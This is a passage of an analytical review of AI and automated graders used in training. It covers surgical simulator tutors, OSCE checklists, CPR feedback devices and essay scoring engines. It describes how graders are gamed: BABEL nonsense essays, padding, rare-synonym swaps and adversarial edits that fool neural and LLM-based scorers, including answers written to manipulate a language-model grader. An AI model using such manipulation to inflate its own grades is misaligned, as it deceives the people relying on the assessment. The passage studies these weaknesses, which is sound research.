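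The form of the advice probably contributed too. Most of it was to reduce something, such as force or acceleration, and it came after the operation, so students couldn't tell when to reduce it. Fazlollahi and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that this kind of advice tends to change behaviour across the board instead of at the right time. A student who slows down everywhere meets the tutor's targets but also loses some speed that did no harm. This is one of the clearest examples of unintended narrowing in the research on AI graders.

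### Testing the finding

The researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. With 180 metrics and a 5 per cent threshold, about nine would change "significantly" in each group by chance. Sixty-two is far more than that, so chance can't plausibly explain the whole pattern.

The 52 metrics don't represent 52 separate side effects, since they all derive from the same 54 variables and many overlap. The counting rule is also weak. A metric counts if it changed significantly among the VOA students but not among the controls, which can happen when both groups changed by nearly the same amount and only one crossed the threshold for significance. The rule also seems to exclude two of the paper's own best examples, because damage to healthy tissue changed significantly in both groups, in opposite directions, and the rate of tumour removal changed significantly only among the controls.

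Comparing the two groups directly at the end of training is better. A strict correction for 180 tests requires a p-value below 0.05/180, or about 0.0003. Based on p-values calculated from the published confidence intervals, the difference in hand speed easily meets this threshold, and the difference in tumour removal meets it at around 0.0002. The difference in healthy tissue damage, at around 0.0009, does not. This correction is harsh when the metrics overlap so much, and the safety benefit may well be real. But the evidence that the VOA slowed students down is stronger than the evidence that it made them safer.

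In the 2022 trial, blinded experts scored the VOA students' economy of movement 1.35 points above the controls', which seems to contradict the finding that the VOA students had become less efficient. Part of the explanation is that the experts rated the sixth operation, on the realistic tumour, while the metrics came from the fifth practice run. Economy of movement also means making few wasted movements, so a student can work slowly and still be economical.

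The simulator is more reliable on whether the hand slowed down, since it measured speed directly and a rater can only estimate it from a video. It is much less useful for judging whether slower was worse. Its benchmark comes from experienced surgeons, and a beginner who works at their speed without their control is dangerous. The controls moved towards the surgeons' rate of tumour removal but did more damage in the process. Human experts are better placed to judge that trade-off, and on the whole they preferred the VOA students. But OSATS mainly measures how a surgeon handles tissue and instruments, so it could miss a student who handles both well but leaves a lot of tumour behind.

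The VOA seems to have made students slower and probably gentler, but nobody knows whether this made them better or worse surgeons overall. Fazlollahi and colleagues ask for experts to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before anyone adopts such a tutor. The laboratory deserves credit for checking other metrics, because the four taught metrics did not reveal the problem.

### Advice during the operation

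The laboratory next used the ICEMS, which had supplied the scores in 2022, as the tutor. In this role it uses six neural networks, one for the overall score and five that monitor the risk of bleeding, the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the force on each instrument and the distance between the instruments. When a student strays more than one standard deviation from expert level for at least a second, a voice gives an instruction. Afterwards the student watches ten-second clips of the errors. Advice given at the moment of the error should avoid some of the indiscriminate slowing that followed the VOA's advice.

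*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) tested the ICEMS on 97 medical students in a single 90-minute session. The ICEMS taught 33 of them, 32 had an instructor in the room who could talk during the operation and demonstrate afterwards, and 32 saw only their scores on the five metrics after each operation. On the fifth practice tumour, the ICEMS students scored 0.33 above the instructor group and 0.27 above the scores-only group. On the realistic tumour, where nobody got any feedback, the groups did not differ significantly. The averages were −0.23 for the ICEMS group, −0.26 for the instructor group and −0.34 for the scores-only group.

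Yilmaz and colleagues think the harder task may have needed more students or more repetitions to show an effect. They consider it less likely that the practice didn't carry over, but that explanation deserves more weight than they give it. The same system corrected the students for an hour and then scored them, yet their advantage on its score shrank to almost nothing on a new tumour with the voice switched off.

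Human raters judged the ICEMS more favourably, giving its students an overall OSATS score of 4.30 on the realistic tumour, against 4.11 for the instructor group and 3.47 for the scores-only group. Only the difference between the ICEMS and scores-only groups was significant. The two raters were also the instructors, but they rated the videos blind, and any bias would more likely have favoured the techniques they taught, so this doesn't undermine the ICEMS result.

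A bigger worry is that the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and their rankings correlated at only 0.26. The same two residents had agreed well in a check before the 2022 trial. The ICEMS score correlated with their average at 0.22. Yilmaz and colleagues write that the two kinds of score may therefore be interchangeable, but that correlation is too weak to support the claim, since one ranking accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The raters' inconsistency explains part of the weak correlation, but the standard correction for unreliable raters raises it only to about 0.35. Either the ICEMS measures something rather different from what these surgeons were judging, or the surgeons weren't judging anything very consistently.

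The trial also gives a reason not to treat human teaching as the gold standard. Students taught by an instructor pressed harder with the forceps than they had at the start, and their estimated risk of injuring healthy tissue rose. An instructor can't feel how hard a student is pressing, but a machine can measure it easily.

### Human instructors with the AI's data

If each kind of teacher misses something, the obvious next step is to combine them. *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, JAMA Surgery, 2025) reports a trial with 87 students in the final analysis. The ICEMS detected errors in all three groups. In the first group, it also gave the instruction by voice. In the second, a neurosurgery resident saw a coloured alert and read out the ICEMS's exact words. In the third, a resident saw the same alert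 and explained the problem in his own words. Students did six practice operations, with feedback on all but the first and last, and then operated on the realistic tumour.

On the fifth operation, students with personalised teaching scored 0.26 higher than those with the AI voice. Students who heard the scripted human scored 0.23 higher than the AI voice group, although the words were identical. On the realistic tumour, the average scores were −0.14 for personalised teaching, −0.32 for the scripted human and −0.35 for the AI voice. The personalised teaching group led the AI voice group by 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.34), a tenth of the whole scale.

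*Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, a follow-up by Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues at the same laboratory, helps to explain the gap. One of the ICEMS's six stock instructions, "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance," is true but doesn't tell a beginner what to do. Students with the AI voice triggered about 12.8 instructions per operation when the coaching began and 12.6 on the last coached operation, so their rate of detected errors hardly changed. With personalised teaching, the number of instructions fell from 8.5 to 4.6.

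The trial is good evidence that a person can make an AI's error signals more useful, but it has several weaknesses. One resident did all the personalised teaching, so the result might reflect an unusually good teacher. The groups' overall scores did not differ significantly on the sixth operation, which students performed without feedback. Giglio and colleagues suggest fatigue as the reason, but tired students should also have struggled on the longer, harder operation that came next, where the difference reappeared. No human rated the results, and the ICEMS was used both to identify the errors to correct and to score the students.

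The follow-up also checked the simulator's raw measurements. On the realistic tumour, the ICEMS had estimated a lower risk of bleeding and of tissue injury for the personalised group than for the AI-voice group. But Davidovic and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much blood the simulated patient lost or how fast students removed healthy tissue. Of the five raw measurements, only the force on the aspirator differed, and the personalised group used less of it. No group had more than thirty students, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. During practice, the personalised group also at times caused less bleeding and damaged less tissue than the AI-voice group. Still, score inflation would produce this pattern, in which the estimated risks improve without a clear improvement in the measured outcomes.

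The system's developers ran all these trials. The 2025 paper discloses that Recai Yilmaz, who led the 2024 trial, has a patent pending on the monitoring method. The 2024 paper declares no competing interests, although it cites that patent application, which names three of the paper's authors. There's no sign that these interests distorted the data, and the laboratory has published unfavorable results about its own products. But no independent group has yet repeated the main findings, and such a group would be better placed to choose a measure of success that the developers didn't build.

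### How far the gains carried

By the usual standard, the realistic operation is a quasi-transfer test, though these papers describe it as a test of skill transfer. It was also fairly easy, because students operated on another simulated tumour, on the same machine, minutes after practising. Anything they had learned about how the machine's handles respond would have helped them just as much in the test. In the landing experiment, a test of this kind favoured the less effective training. The laboratory says studies using animal brain tissue are forthcoming.

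Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction on learning*, pooled trials comparing AI tutoring with expert instruction, from a search that ended in August 2025. Four studies qualified, and three were the McGill trials from 2022, 2024 and 2025. The pooled advantage for AI on the ICEMS score was 0.25, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.76, and results varied widely between studies. Without the 2022 trial, the advantage was zero.

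The pooled figure means less than it appears to. For the 2022 trial, Hanna and colleagues used a difference of 0.76, which matches the gap on the last practice tumour, while the near-zero differences they used for the other two trials match the gaps on the realistic tumour. Judging by the participant numbers, the "expert instruction" group they took from the 2025 trial was the one whose instructor read out the AI's script, so that comparison hardly tests AI against human teaching. The 2022 result would still stand out if all three trials were compared on the realistic tumour, because its gap there was 0.53. The most likely reason is that the remote, scripted instruction in that trial was weak teaching.

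AI tutoring scored 0.20 points higher on the seven-point OSATS scale, which is too small a difference to matter much in practice. About 80 per cent of the weight came from the one study outside McGill, a Taiwanese pilot on stitching that the review rates at high risk of bias. Removing any one study made the difference non-significant. Hanna and colleagues conclude that AI tutors are roughly comparable to human instructors in simulation and should assist them, not replace them. This seems fair if the question is only about simulator scores, where the evidence is thin but doesn't favour either side by much.

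The review also describes one trial with real patients, in which 18 novice surgeons in China each performed five supervised gallbladder removals. One group had half-hour coaching sessions built around an AI analysis of their operations, while the other studied on their own. The coached surgeons improved more in both performance and safety. The trial was much closer to the real task than anything from the NeuroVR, but because the other surgeons had no coach, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI's analysis and how much from half an hour's attention after each operation.

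## Clinical checklists, scored patient cases and CPR feedback devices

A surgical simulator can measure how hard a student presses on the forceps. But much of a doctor's skill is deciding what to ask and what to do next, which no sensor records, so medical schools often grade it with a checklist of things a good doctor should do.

### Checklists in simulated examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students go from room to room and spend a few minutes in each with an actor playing a patient. An examiner or the actor uses a checklist to mark whether the student did things such as ask about smoking or family history. Many examiners also give a global rating of the student's overall performance. Although a person fills in the checklist, only the listed items count towards its score, so it is much like Edgenuity's keywords.

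*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) tested whether checklist scores and global ratings rise with experience. Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors each interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients. The practising doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

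Suppose a checklist has 20 items, and an experienced doctor suspects the right diagnosis within two minutes. She asks only the six listed questions that separate it from the likely alternatives, and scores 30 per cent. A student with no idea what is wrong works through 16 items and scores 80 per cent. The student scores higher because marks are given for collecting information, regardless of whether the person knows which information matters.

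Examiners gave high ratings to interviews that scored poorly on the checklist, but the practising doctors' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the other groups', so the study doesn't show that asking less led to better medicine. The reversal seems to be less common than the paper's title implies. In later research on internal medicine residents, global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one of 27 stations. Those residents were all within four years of finishing medical school, though, and may not yet have developed a practising doctor's shortcuts.

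### What students do when they know the list

Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations*, filmed 12 British students in 21 practice consultations that closely resembled their clinical exams (OSCEs), then watched the films with them and asked what they had been thinking. One student said she didn't need some of her questions for her diagnosis, but asked them because she "thought that would be a mark on the sheet". Another kept asking questions after she thought she knew the answer, to tick boxes. A third was sure he could get full marks by writing out the likely checklists beforehand.

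This is gaming, and the students spoke openly about it. They were volunteers from one medical school, so the study can't show how common the behaviour is, but the examiners interviewed for *OSCE rater cognition* also worried that students learn to pass the exam instead of learning to do the work. One of the British students used her list of questions with a real patient on her first visit to a general practice. She felt that doing so might almost offend people, and tried to drop the habit. Patients' reactions may therefore correct some of what the exam teaches, at least in students who notice them.

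An experiment with leaked exam content gives a better idea of how much knowing the list helps. In *Cheating in OSCEs*, Gotzmann, De Champlain and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 76 third-year students into three groups before an eight-station exam. One group got no advance information, one got the topics, and one got detailed content.

| Advance information | Checklist score | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
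| None | 60.3% | 77.6% |
| Topics only | 64.9% | 82.6% |
| Detailed content | 79.1% | 83.1% |

Knowing the topics raised both the checklist score and the rating by about five points, perhaps because students revised the right material. Knowing the details added another 14 points to the checklist score but almost nothing to the rating. Those 14 points look like score inflation, although the ratings started higher and so had less room to rise. *The effect of defined violations of test security on admissions outcomes* reports that other experiments on leaked OSCE content have had mixed results.

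One remedy is to shorten the checklist to the items that help to decide between competing diagnoses. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) had clinicians pick out such items from the checklists for six cases, which had about 20 items each. They then compared the long and short lists using the exam results of 155 students. Individual items on the short lists separated strong students from weak ones better (0.42 against 0.28 on a standard index), and the actors playing the patients recorded them more accurately.

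In the invented example, a seven-item list that included the experienced doctor's six questions would give her 86 per cent. That removes the penalty for efficiency, but a student who had memorised all 20 items would still get 100 per cent. Yudkowsky and colleagues scored a single exam in two ways, so their results can't show how students would prepare once they knew about the shorter lists, which would also be easier to memorise.

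### Patient cases scored by computer

A checklist that only adds marks encourages students to do everything on it. The computer-based case simulations in Step 3, the final stage of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), are meant to avoid this. The candidate reads a patient's history, types in orders for tests and treatments, and moves a simulated clock forward to see what happens. According to USMLE's *Step 3 Common Questions*, the feedback on practice cases lists actions that would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

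This approach goes back to the exam's early development. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* describes field tests in 1989 and 1990 that matched candidates' requests against 3,000 recognised actions. A committee specified which actions were essential and which candidates should avoid, with partial credit for timing and sequence. *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts* then fitted a scoring formula to experts' ratings of a sample of performances, much as developers do for essay engines. This formula penalises an unnecessary test only as much as the experts did when they rated the sample.

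The size of the penalty determines whether it pays to guess. Suppose a test adds g points if the patient needs it and costs c points if not, and the candidate thinks there is a probability p that it is needed. Ordering it raises the expected score when

p > c / (g + c)

If g is 1 and c is 0.25, the candidate should order any test with more than a 20 per cent chance of being needed. If c is zero, the candidate should order everything that might help. Candidates therefore have some room to over-order, because the official scoring includes a category of actions that don't affect the score.

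Other features of the simulation make it harder to exploit. Candidates have to think of each order themselves, although the software offers matching options once they type a few letters. Physical examinations use up simulated time, and a case can end within minutes once the candidate has met its objectives, which cuts short any further investigation. The patient may also worsen despite ideal care or improve despite poor care, so candidates can't work out their score from the patient's condition.

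Candidates get contradictory advice about whether they lose points for unnecessary tests. The coaching company Elite Medical Prep says in *The Ultimate Step 3 Case Simulations Study Guide* that such tests generally aren't penalised unless they are invasive. Oncourse, a rival study service, warns that candidates lose points for unnecessary orders, such as a head scan for a simple headache. Neither is good evidence of how the exam works, but candidates' beliefs about the scoring affect how they practise, and someone who follows Elite Medical Prep's advice will practise ordering more tests.

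Little is known about whether the penalties work. Much of the research is about the scoring itself. *Comparison of Automated Scoring Methods for a Computerized Performance Assessment*, for example, compares five ways of scoring the cases by machine. The most important question is whether preparing for these cases leads doctors to order fewer unnecessary tests for real patients, and there seems to be no published study of that.

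### Language models as examiners

Language models can now both play the patient and grade the interview. In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, Borg, Schiött and colleagues (2026) had 115 medical students at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm practise on virtual rheumatology patients, some of them played by a talking robot head. After each conversation with the robot, 61 students got a page of written feedback from language models that had assessed the transcript against a rubric, and the other 54 got none. All the students then interviewed a human actor, and a rheumatologist who didn't know their group scored them out of ten.

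The students with AI feedback averaged 7.39, against 6.68 for the others, and 97 per cent passed, against 80 per cent. About three fifths of the gap in average scores came from general history-taking, the standard questions a doctor might ask any patient. This was the only one of five areas in which the groups differed significantly. They scored almost the same on questions about the patient's particular complaint, which the feedback also covered. They didn't differ significantly on diagnosis and management either, but that area was worth only one point, and the feedback didn't address the accuracy of students' diagnoses.

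The gain carried over to a new interview scored by a blinded rheumatologist, even though the students had practised in English and took the exam in Swedish. But the rheumatologist also used a rubric, and the improvement came where a memorised list of questions helps most. The students may have become more thorough, or they may have learned to cover more checklist items. The researchers also didn't assign students at random, but allocated them by hospital and alternated the two conditions from week to week.

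Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores*, followed 473 students at Shantou University in China whose practice interviews were scored by a language model. Their average practice scores correlated at 0.39 with their marks from human examiners, who had no access to the practice records. The correlation was nearly as high (0.37) among students whose exam patient had a complaint not covered in the practice cases, so the practice scores reflect more than familiarity with particular cases.

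This could be true even if the practice didn't help, because able students would do well with both graders. Adding the number of practice sessions to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of exam marks, but this is weak evidence against practice because the number varied little, with most students doing six or seven. The AI score also tracked the content of the interview about twice as closely as it tracked communication, so a student who practised only to raise it would have less reason to work on listening to the patient.

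### Chest compressions with the device switched off

In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), a rescuer pushes down on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped. Guidelines for adults call for compressions 5 to 6 centimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest rising fully after each one. Sensors in a training manikin or a separate device can measure all of this, and the trainee gets a visual or spoken prompt to push harder or slow down. The trainer can then switch off the feedback but keep the sensors recording, which gives an unusually clean test of how well the trainee performs without feedback.

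*Influence of Training With Corrective Feedback Devices on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills Acquisition* (Nicolau, Jorge and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 randomised trials that compared training with CPR feedback devices to ordinary training. Most of the trials tested trainees without feedback. In one, 125 Italian high school students practised for two minutes with either a device or an instructor. A week later, with no feedback, the device group averaged 90 per cent on an overall compression score and the instructor group averaged 67 per cent. In another trial, lifeguards who had trained with a device made 68 per cent of their compressions at the correct depth one to two weeks later, while those taught by an instructor made 31 per cent at the correct depth.

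Three trials, with 366 people in total, tested for longer-term effects. The device groups were ahead on compression depth by 18 percentage points after three months and by 8 points after nine to twelve months. The advantage shrank but didn't become the disadvantage that the guidance hypothesis might have predicted. Perhaps trainees can learn what a correct compression feels like because the chest pushes back every time.

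The benefit after a few weeks is fairly convincing, but its size after a year is much less certain. In one of the three long-term trials, the device group practised at least once a month throughout, so its advantage reflects extra practice as well as feedback. Another reported similar results in both groups overall. Nicolau and colleagues rate eight of the 20 trials as at high risk of bias and the evidence on retention as low certainty.

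More recent trials suggest that the kind of feedback matters. Liu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of a novel wearable feedback device on cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, tested 605 Chinese medical students on a manikin straight after training. Students trained with an instructor's feedback got 72 per cent of compressions to the correct depth, and those trained with live feedback from a wearable device got 83 per cent. A third group, who also got a report after each two-minute practice and had to choose their weakest point to work on next, reached 90 per cent. Their compression rate and release of the chest were no worse, so there was no sign that working on one measure at a time made them neglect the others. The trial had no delayed test, so it can't show whether the extra gain lasted.

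*Impact of a Real-Time Feedback Device on the Quality of Chest Compressions* (D'Argent, Vandenabeele and colleagues, 2026) tested members of the public in Belgium four months after training. The device group kept using the device during the tests, so the study did not measure how well they performed without it. They gave more of their compressions at the right rate than the control group (54 per cent against 36 per cent) and placed their hands better, but were not significantly better on depth. The researchers suggest that strength, fatigue and fear of hurting someone limit how much the device's prompts can help. Many people dropped out before the second test, especially from the control group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

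CPR devices probably do better than checklists because their measurements are close to the skill. A trainee can't raise the depth reading on a manikin without pushing deeper, whereas a student can ask about family history without knowing what the answer would mean. The McGill tutor also measured force directly, and its students still slowed down in ways they weren't told to, so direct measurement isn't enough by itself. But chest compression is a much simpler task than removing a tumour, and depth, rate, release and hand position cover most of it.

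Nicolau and colleagues cite reports of CPR feedback devices that overestimate compression depth, which can happen when a mattress sinks under the patient and the device counts that movement too. D'Argent and colleagues warn that a rescuer who puts the device in the wrong place may then press in the wrong place throughout. The tests all used manikins, so they don't show whether a trainee would recognise a cardiac arrest or be willing to push hard enough on a real person to break a rib.

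## Essay scoring engines: nonsense that scores well, and what pupils learn

Essay scoring engines measure features such as word length, which are much less closely tied to writing skill than the depth of a chest compression is to CPR skill, because a writer can use longer words without having more to say. Since 2001, researchers have repeatedly shown that bad essays can score well. The evidence on whether pupils who practise with these engines become better writers is more encouraging.

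### How an engine turns an essay into a number

A feature-based engine such as e-rater, the ETS engine, measures a set of properties of the text and adds them up:

S = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature and each w is its weight, which ETS fits to human scores by linear regression. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists nine features for the 2014 version. Three count errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. The other six cover organisation, development, sentence variety, correct use of prepositions and common word pairings, word rarity, and word length. Each exam task has its own weights.

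Some of these measures are simpler than their names suggest. According to Perelman, e-rater calculates organisation and development from the number of sections in the essay (roughly, its paragraphs) and their average length.

An invented example shows the weakness. Suppose an engine scores essays from 1 to 6 with

S = 1 + 0.4L + 0.6V − 0.5E

where L is the length in hundreds of words, V measures how rare the words are, and E is the number of errors per hundred words. A thoughtful 500-word essay with V = 1.5 and E = 0.2 gets 1 + 2 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.8. Five hundred words of error-free nonsense with V = 3 get 1 + 2 + 1.8 = 4.8. The formula has no term for whether the essay makes sense. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, when anyone can buy books by the foot.

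ETS also runs separate checks, called advisories, that flag essays for being off topic, very repetitive or otherwise odd. In high-stakes exams a flagged essay usually goes to a human.

### Fooling e-rater

In ETS's own 2001 experiment, Powers and colleagues found that it was easier to get an undeservedly high score than an undeservedly low one. According to Cahill and colleagues, the invited experts succeeded by using repetition, varied sentence structure, sophisticated vocabulary and phrases that signal an argument. Teachers recommend the last three, so it isn't absurd to reward them, but e-rater gave credit for them whether or not the essay contained an argument.

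In 2014 Bejar, Flor and two colleagues took essays from the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, and replaced up to 5 per cent of the words, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms, as an ordinary candidate might do from a memorised list. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores didn't change. Perelman objects that 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The result is therefore reassuring only about light use of such synonyms.

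The same year, Perelman and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking gibberish full of rare words. A typical sentence is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The team met once a week and finished it in four weeks. BABEL's essays got high scores from all four engines the team could access, including e-rater.

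The e-rater scores came from ScoreItNow, a website where people preparing for the GRE could pay to have practice essays marked. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists 38 of them, on a six-point scale. Sixteen essays got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. The accompanying comments also praised the gibberish, for example because it "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

Length seems to have made much of the difference between a good score and a perfect one. The four essays that got only a 4 were the four shortest, at 481 to 536 words. Of the 21 essays with at least 950 words, 14 got a 6, compared with two of the 17 shorter ones. Perelman had reached these lengths by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. (One essay ran to 1,071 words and got a zero, with an advisory that it was too long to score.)

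### The detector, and the argument about it

Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, responded by generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and raised no advisories. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammaticality, gave somewhat lower scores on most tasks, but scores on one test of English proficiency didn't change. Cahill and colleagues say the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

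They then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones using the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly, because BABEL's vocabulary is so rare that its rarity scores hardly overlapped with those of real candidates. A linear formula keeps adding credit as words get rarer, even far outside the range of the essays used to set its weights, so the same rare words that produced BABEL's high scores also made its essays easy to detect.

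The detector flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 essays from real exams. Human raters had already given all but one of these the lowest mark or judged them unscorable. In one flagged essay, the writer referred to a "perusing" section, presumably meaning a reading passage, and seems to have swapped in synonyms without knowing what they meant.

Perelman calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem". He concedes that no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room, and says he built it to show what the engines reward. He worries that candidates can learn milder versions of the same tricks, such as padding and memorised lists of long words, which the detector probably wouldn't catch. Cahill and colleagues also expect essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify. They tried a more general measure, based on how closely the words in an essay relate in meaning.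 On four of the five exam tasks, it separated nearly all the BABEL essays from the real ones, but on the fifth the two groups overlapped considerably.

ETS's other defence is human marking. According to the GRE rules Perelman quotes, a trained person and e-rater both mark each essay. If their scores closely agree, the final mark is the average. If not, a second person marks the essay and the machine's score isn't used. A BABEL essay would therefore fail, because a human would give it the lowest mark and e-rater's score would be four or five points higher. Smaller distortions can still affect the final mark. If padding lifts the machine's score by half a point and the two scores still count as agreeing, the candidate gains a quarter of a point.

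BABEL shows that scoring engines are vulnerable, but that isn't evidence that real candidates exploit them. Perelman says that test preparation companies know what e-rater rewards and teach it, but he gives little direct evidence. One of his examples is a batch of college placement essays, described in 1983, that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. Those candidates were writing for human readers, so this kind of coaching predates e-rater.

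Perelman's best evidence is a 2012 study by ETS researchers, which found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might be the reason, because e-rater would reward long memorised passages that a human might recognise as off topic. But Perelman also offers another explanation. E-rater misses about half of all mistakes with "a" and "the", which he thinks may favour native speakers of Mandarin. If he's right, some of the gap would exist even without coaching.

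The BABEL essays show that e-rater, at least until 2016, couldn't distinguish meaningful essays from nonsense. This is much less serious in an exam, where a human also scores the essay, than on a practice site like ScoreItNow, where the machine's score is the only one. Cahill and colleagues suggest that a practice site could give a detected BABEL essay a zero. But a student who pads her essays in good faith would still get a higher score and encouraging comments.

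### Neural networks and language models

From the mid-2010s, researchers increasingly replaced hand-picked features with neural networks that learn from scored essays which patterns in the text predict a human mark. These networks agree better with human raters, but they can still reward things like length. It is also harder to find out what they reward, because there is no list of features to read.

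In *Calling Out Bluff* (2020), Singla, Bhatia and colleagues tested five scoring models, most of them neural, on answers by American high school students. They altered up to a quarter of each answer by adding song lyrics, false statements or lines from political speeches, shuffling the sentences, or cutting the ending. Human raters lowered their scores by about three to four points on a ten-point scale. The models took off two at most, and for some alterations they raised the score by as much as a point. The team also tested the models on BABEL essays, one of which the five models scored between 2 and 5 on a six-point scale.

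Singla and colleagues conclude that no published model was robust, but their results varied considerably between models. One neural network from 2016 lowered the score of about 91 per cent of the answers with added material, typically by around a quarter of the scale, which is close to what the humans did. An open-source feature-based engine raised the score of about 80 per cent of the altered answers in one set of tests, though usually only slightly. Training a grader against particular tricks doesn't necessarily protect it against others. A third model had been trained to spot shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays, but still raised the score of more than a third of the answers with irrelevant additions.

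Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that the old trick of duplicating an essay's text could still fool a neural scorer built on DeBERTa, a language model that developers adapt by training it on scored essays. The grader Walsh and Ivan tested, which resisted this trick, is newer and built on GPT-5 models.

Walsh and Ivan also had a language model rewrite answers in longer words and sentences, a milder version of BABEL's main technique. This raised the reading level by nearly three school grades, but the mean score rose only from 3.11 to 3.22 on a five-point scale. Scrambling up to 30 per cent of the characters also made very little difference. But their test measures skills such as teamwork, and they designed the grader to ignore the quality of the writing. An engine for a writing exam can't do that, because vocabulary and sentence structure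 are part of what it is supposed to measure. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test.

They also tested off-topic answers by pairing answers with the wrong questions. The mean score fell to 1.69 when the new question was about a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it was about the same skill. Since the lowest possible score is 1, answers to the wrong question about the right skill kept, on average, about two thirds of their marks above the minimum. It might therefore be worth preparing one all-purpose answer about collaboration, although the experiment reassigned answers at random and didn't test any written for that purpose.

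Other recent graders also have blind spots. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested a short-answer grader with three kinds of simulated gaming. Before its developers trained it to resist them, the grader accepted 6, 19 and 44 per cent of the fake answers of each kind as correct. The most successful kind listed as many plausible answers as possible, much like the Edgenuity keyword strings. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) found that both essay engines and language models often gave harmful essays higher scores than ordinary argumentative ones. That is an error only if an essay mark should reflect what the writer is arguing for, but many teachers would think it should.

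Simple attempts to manipulate a language model into giving a good mark seem to be less of a problem with short answers. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), the grader rejected more than 90 per cent of answers that were empty or written to manipulate it.

Language models now do well at marking answers written in good faith. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 15 openly available models to mark 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine against 103 criteria. For 91 of the criteria, agreement among the raters stayed the same or rose when the best combination of model and prompt replaced one human rater. This result probably overstates the models' performance somewhat, because it uses the best of hundreds of combinations. The students also hadn't practised against these models.

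### Revised drafts and new essays

All these demonstrations involve experts or software trying to fool an engine. Most pupils get automated scoring as feedback on their classwork and are usually trying to write well, but the feedback could still mislead them. Perelman reports that Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, flags any paragraph with fewer than four sentences. In studies from 2006 to 2010, it caught only about a quarter of preposition errors and 40 per cent of article errors, and a fifth of its preposition flags were wrong. A pupil who followed Criterion's advice might have learned mainly to write longer paragraphs, though today's language models are far better at grammar.

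To find out whether pupils have learned anything from software feedback, researchers have to mark a new essay written without it. If the software points out six mistakes in a draft and the pupil fixes them, the draft is better, but she may make the same six mistakes next week.

Several classroom studies have found gains on revised drafts. Horbach, Laarmann-Quante and colleagues (2022) gave some students automated feedback on five criteria and gave a control group only a description of each criterion. The students with feedback improved their drafts more on two of the five criteria, in both human and automatic scoring. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) found that feedback from a language model improved secondary students' revisions and motivation.

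For new essays, the best place to start is a meta-analysis by Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer (2023), *Automated feedback and writing*. It pooled 20 studies with 2,828 learners and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations over control groups, most of which got either no feedback or feedback from teachers or classmates. The split by type of task was the reverse of what one might fear:

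| Outcome | Average benefit (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised draft | 0.27 | No |
| New writing task | 0.65 | Yes |
| Test straight after the training | 0.57 | Yes |
| Test after a delay | 0.27 | No |

The evidence for learning was stronger than the evidence for better revisions, which surprised the researchers. But the difference between 0.27 and 0.65 was not significant, so the order may not mean much. The difference might also reflect the length of the training. Programmes of one or two sessions had little effect (0.18) and longer ones had more (0.66), and a study of revision can easily fit into one lesson. There were too few studies to check whether length explained the difference.

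The effects also vary widely around the average. Fleckenstein and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −1.02 to 2.12, so some uses of automated feedback may do harm. They compared studies in seven ways, but did not compare those where humans marked the final essays with those where the software did. That comparison would be the most useful one for judging whether pupils learn to write or learn the grader.

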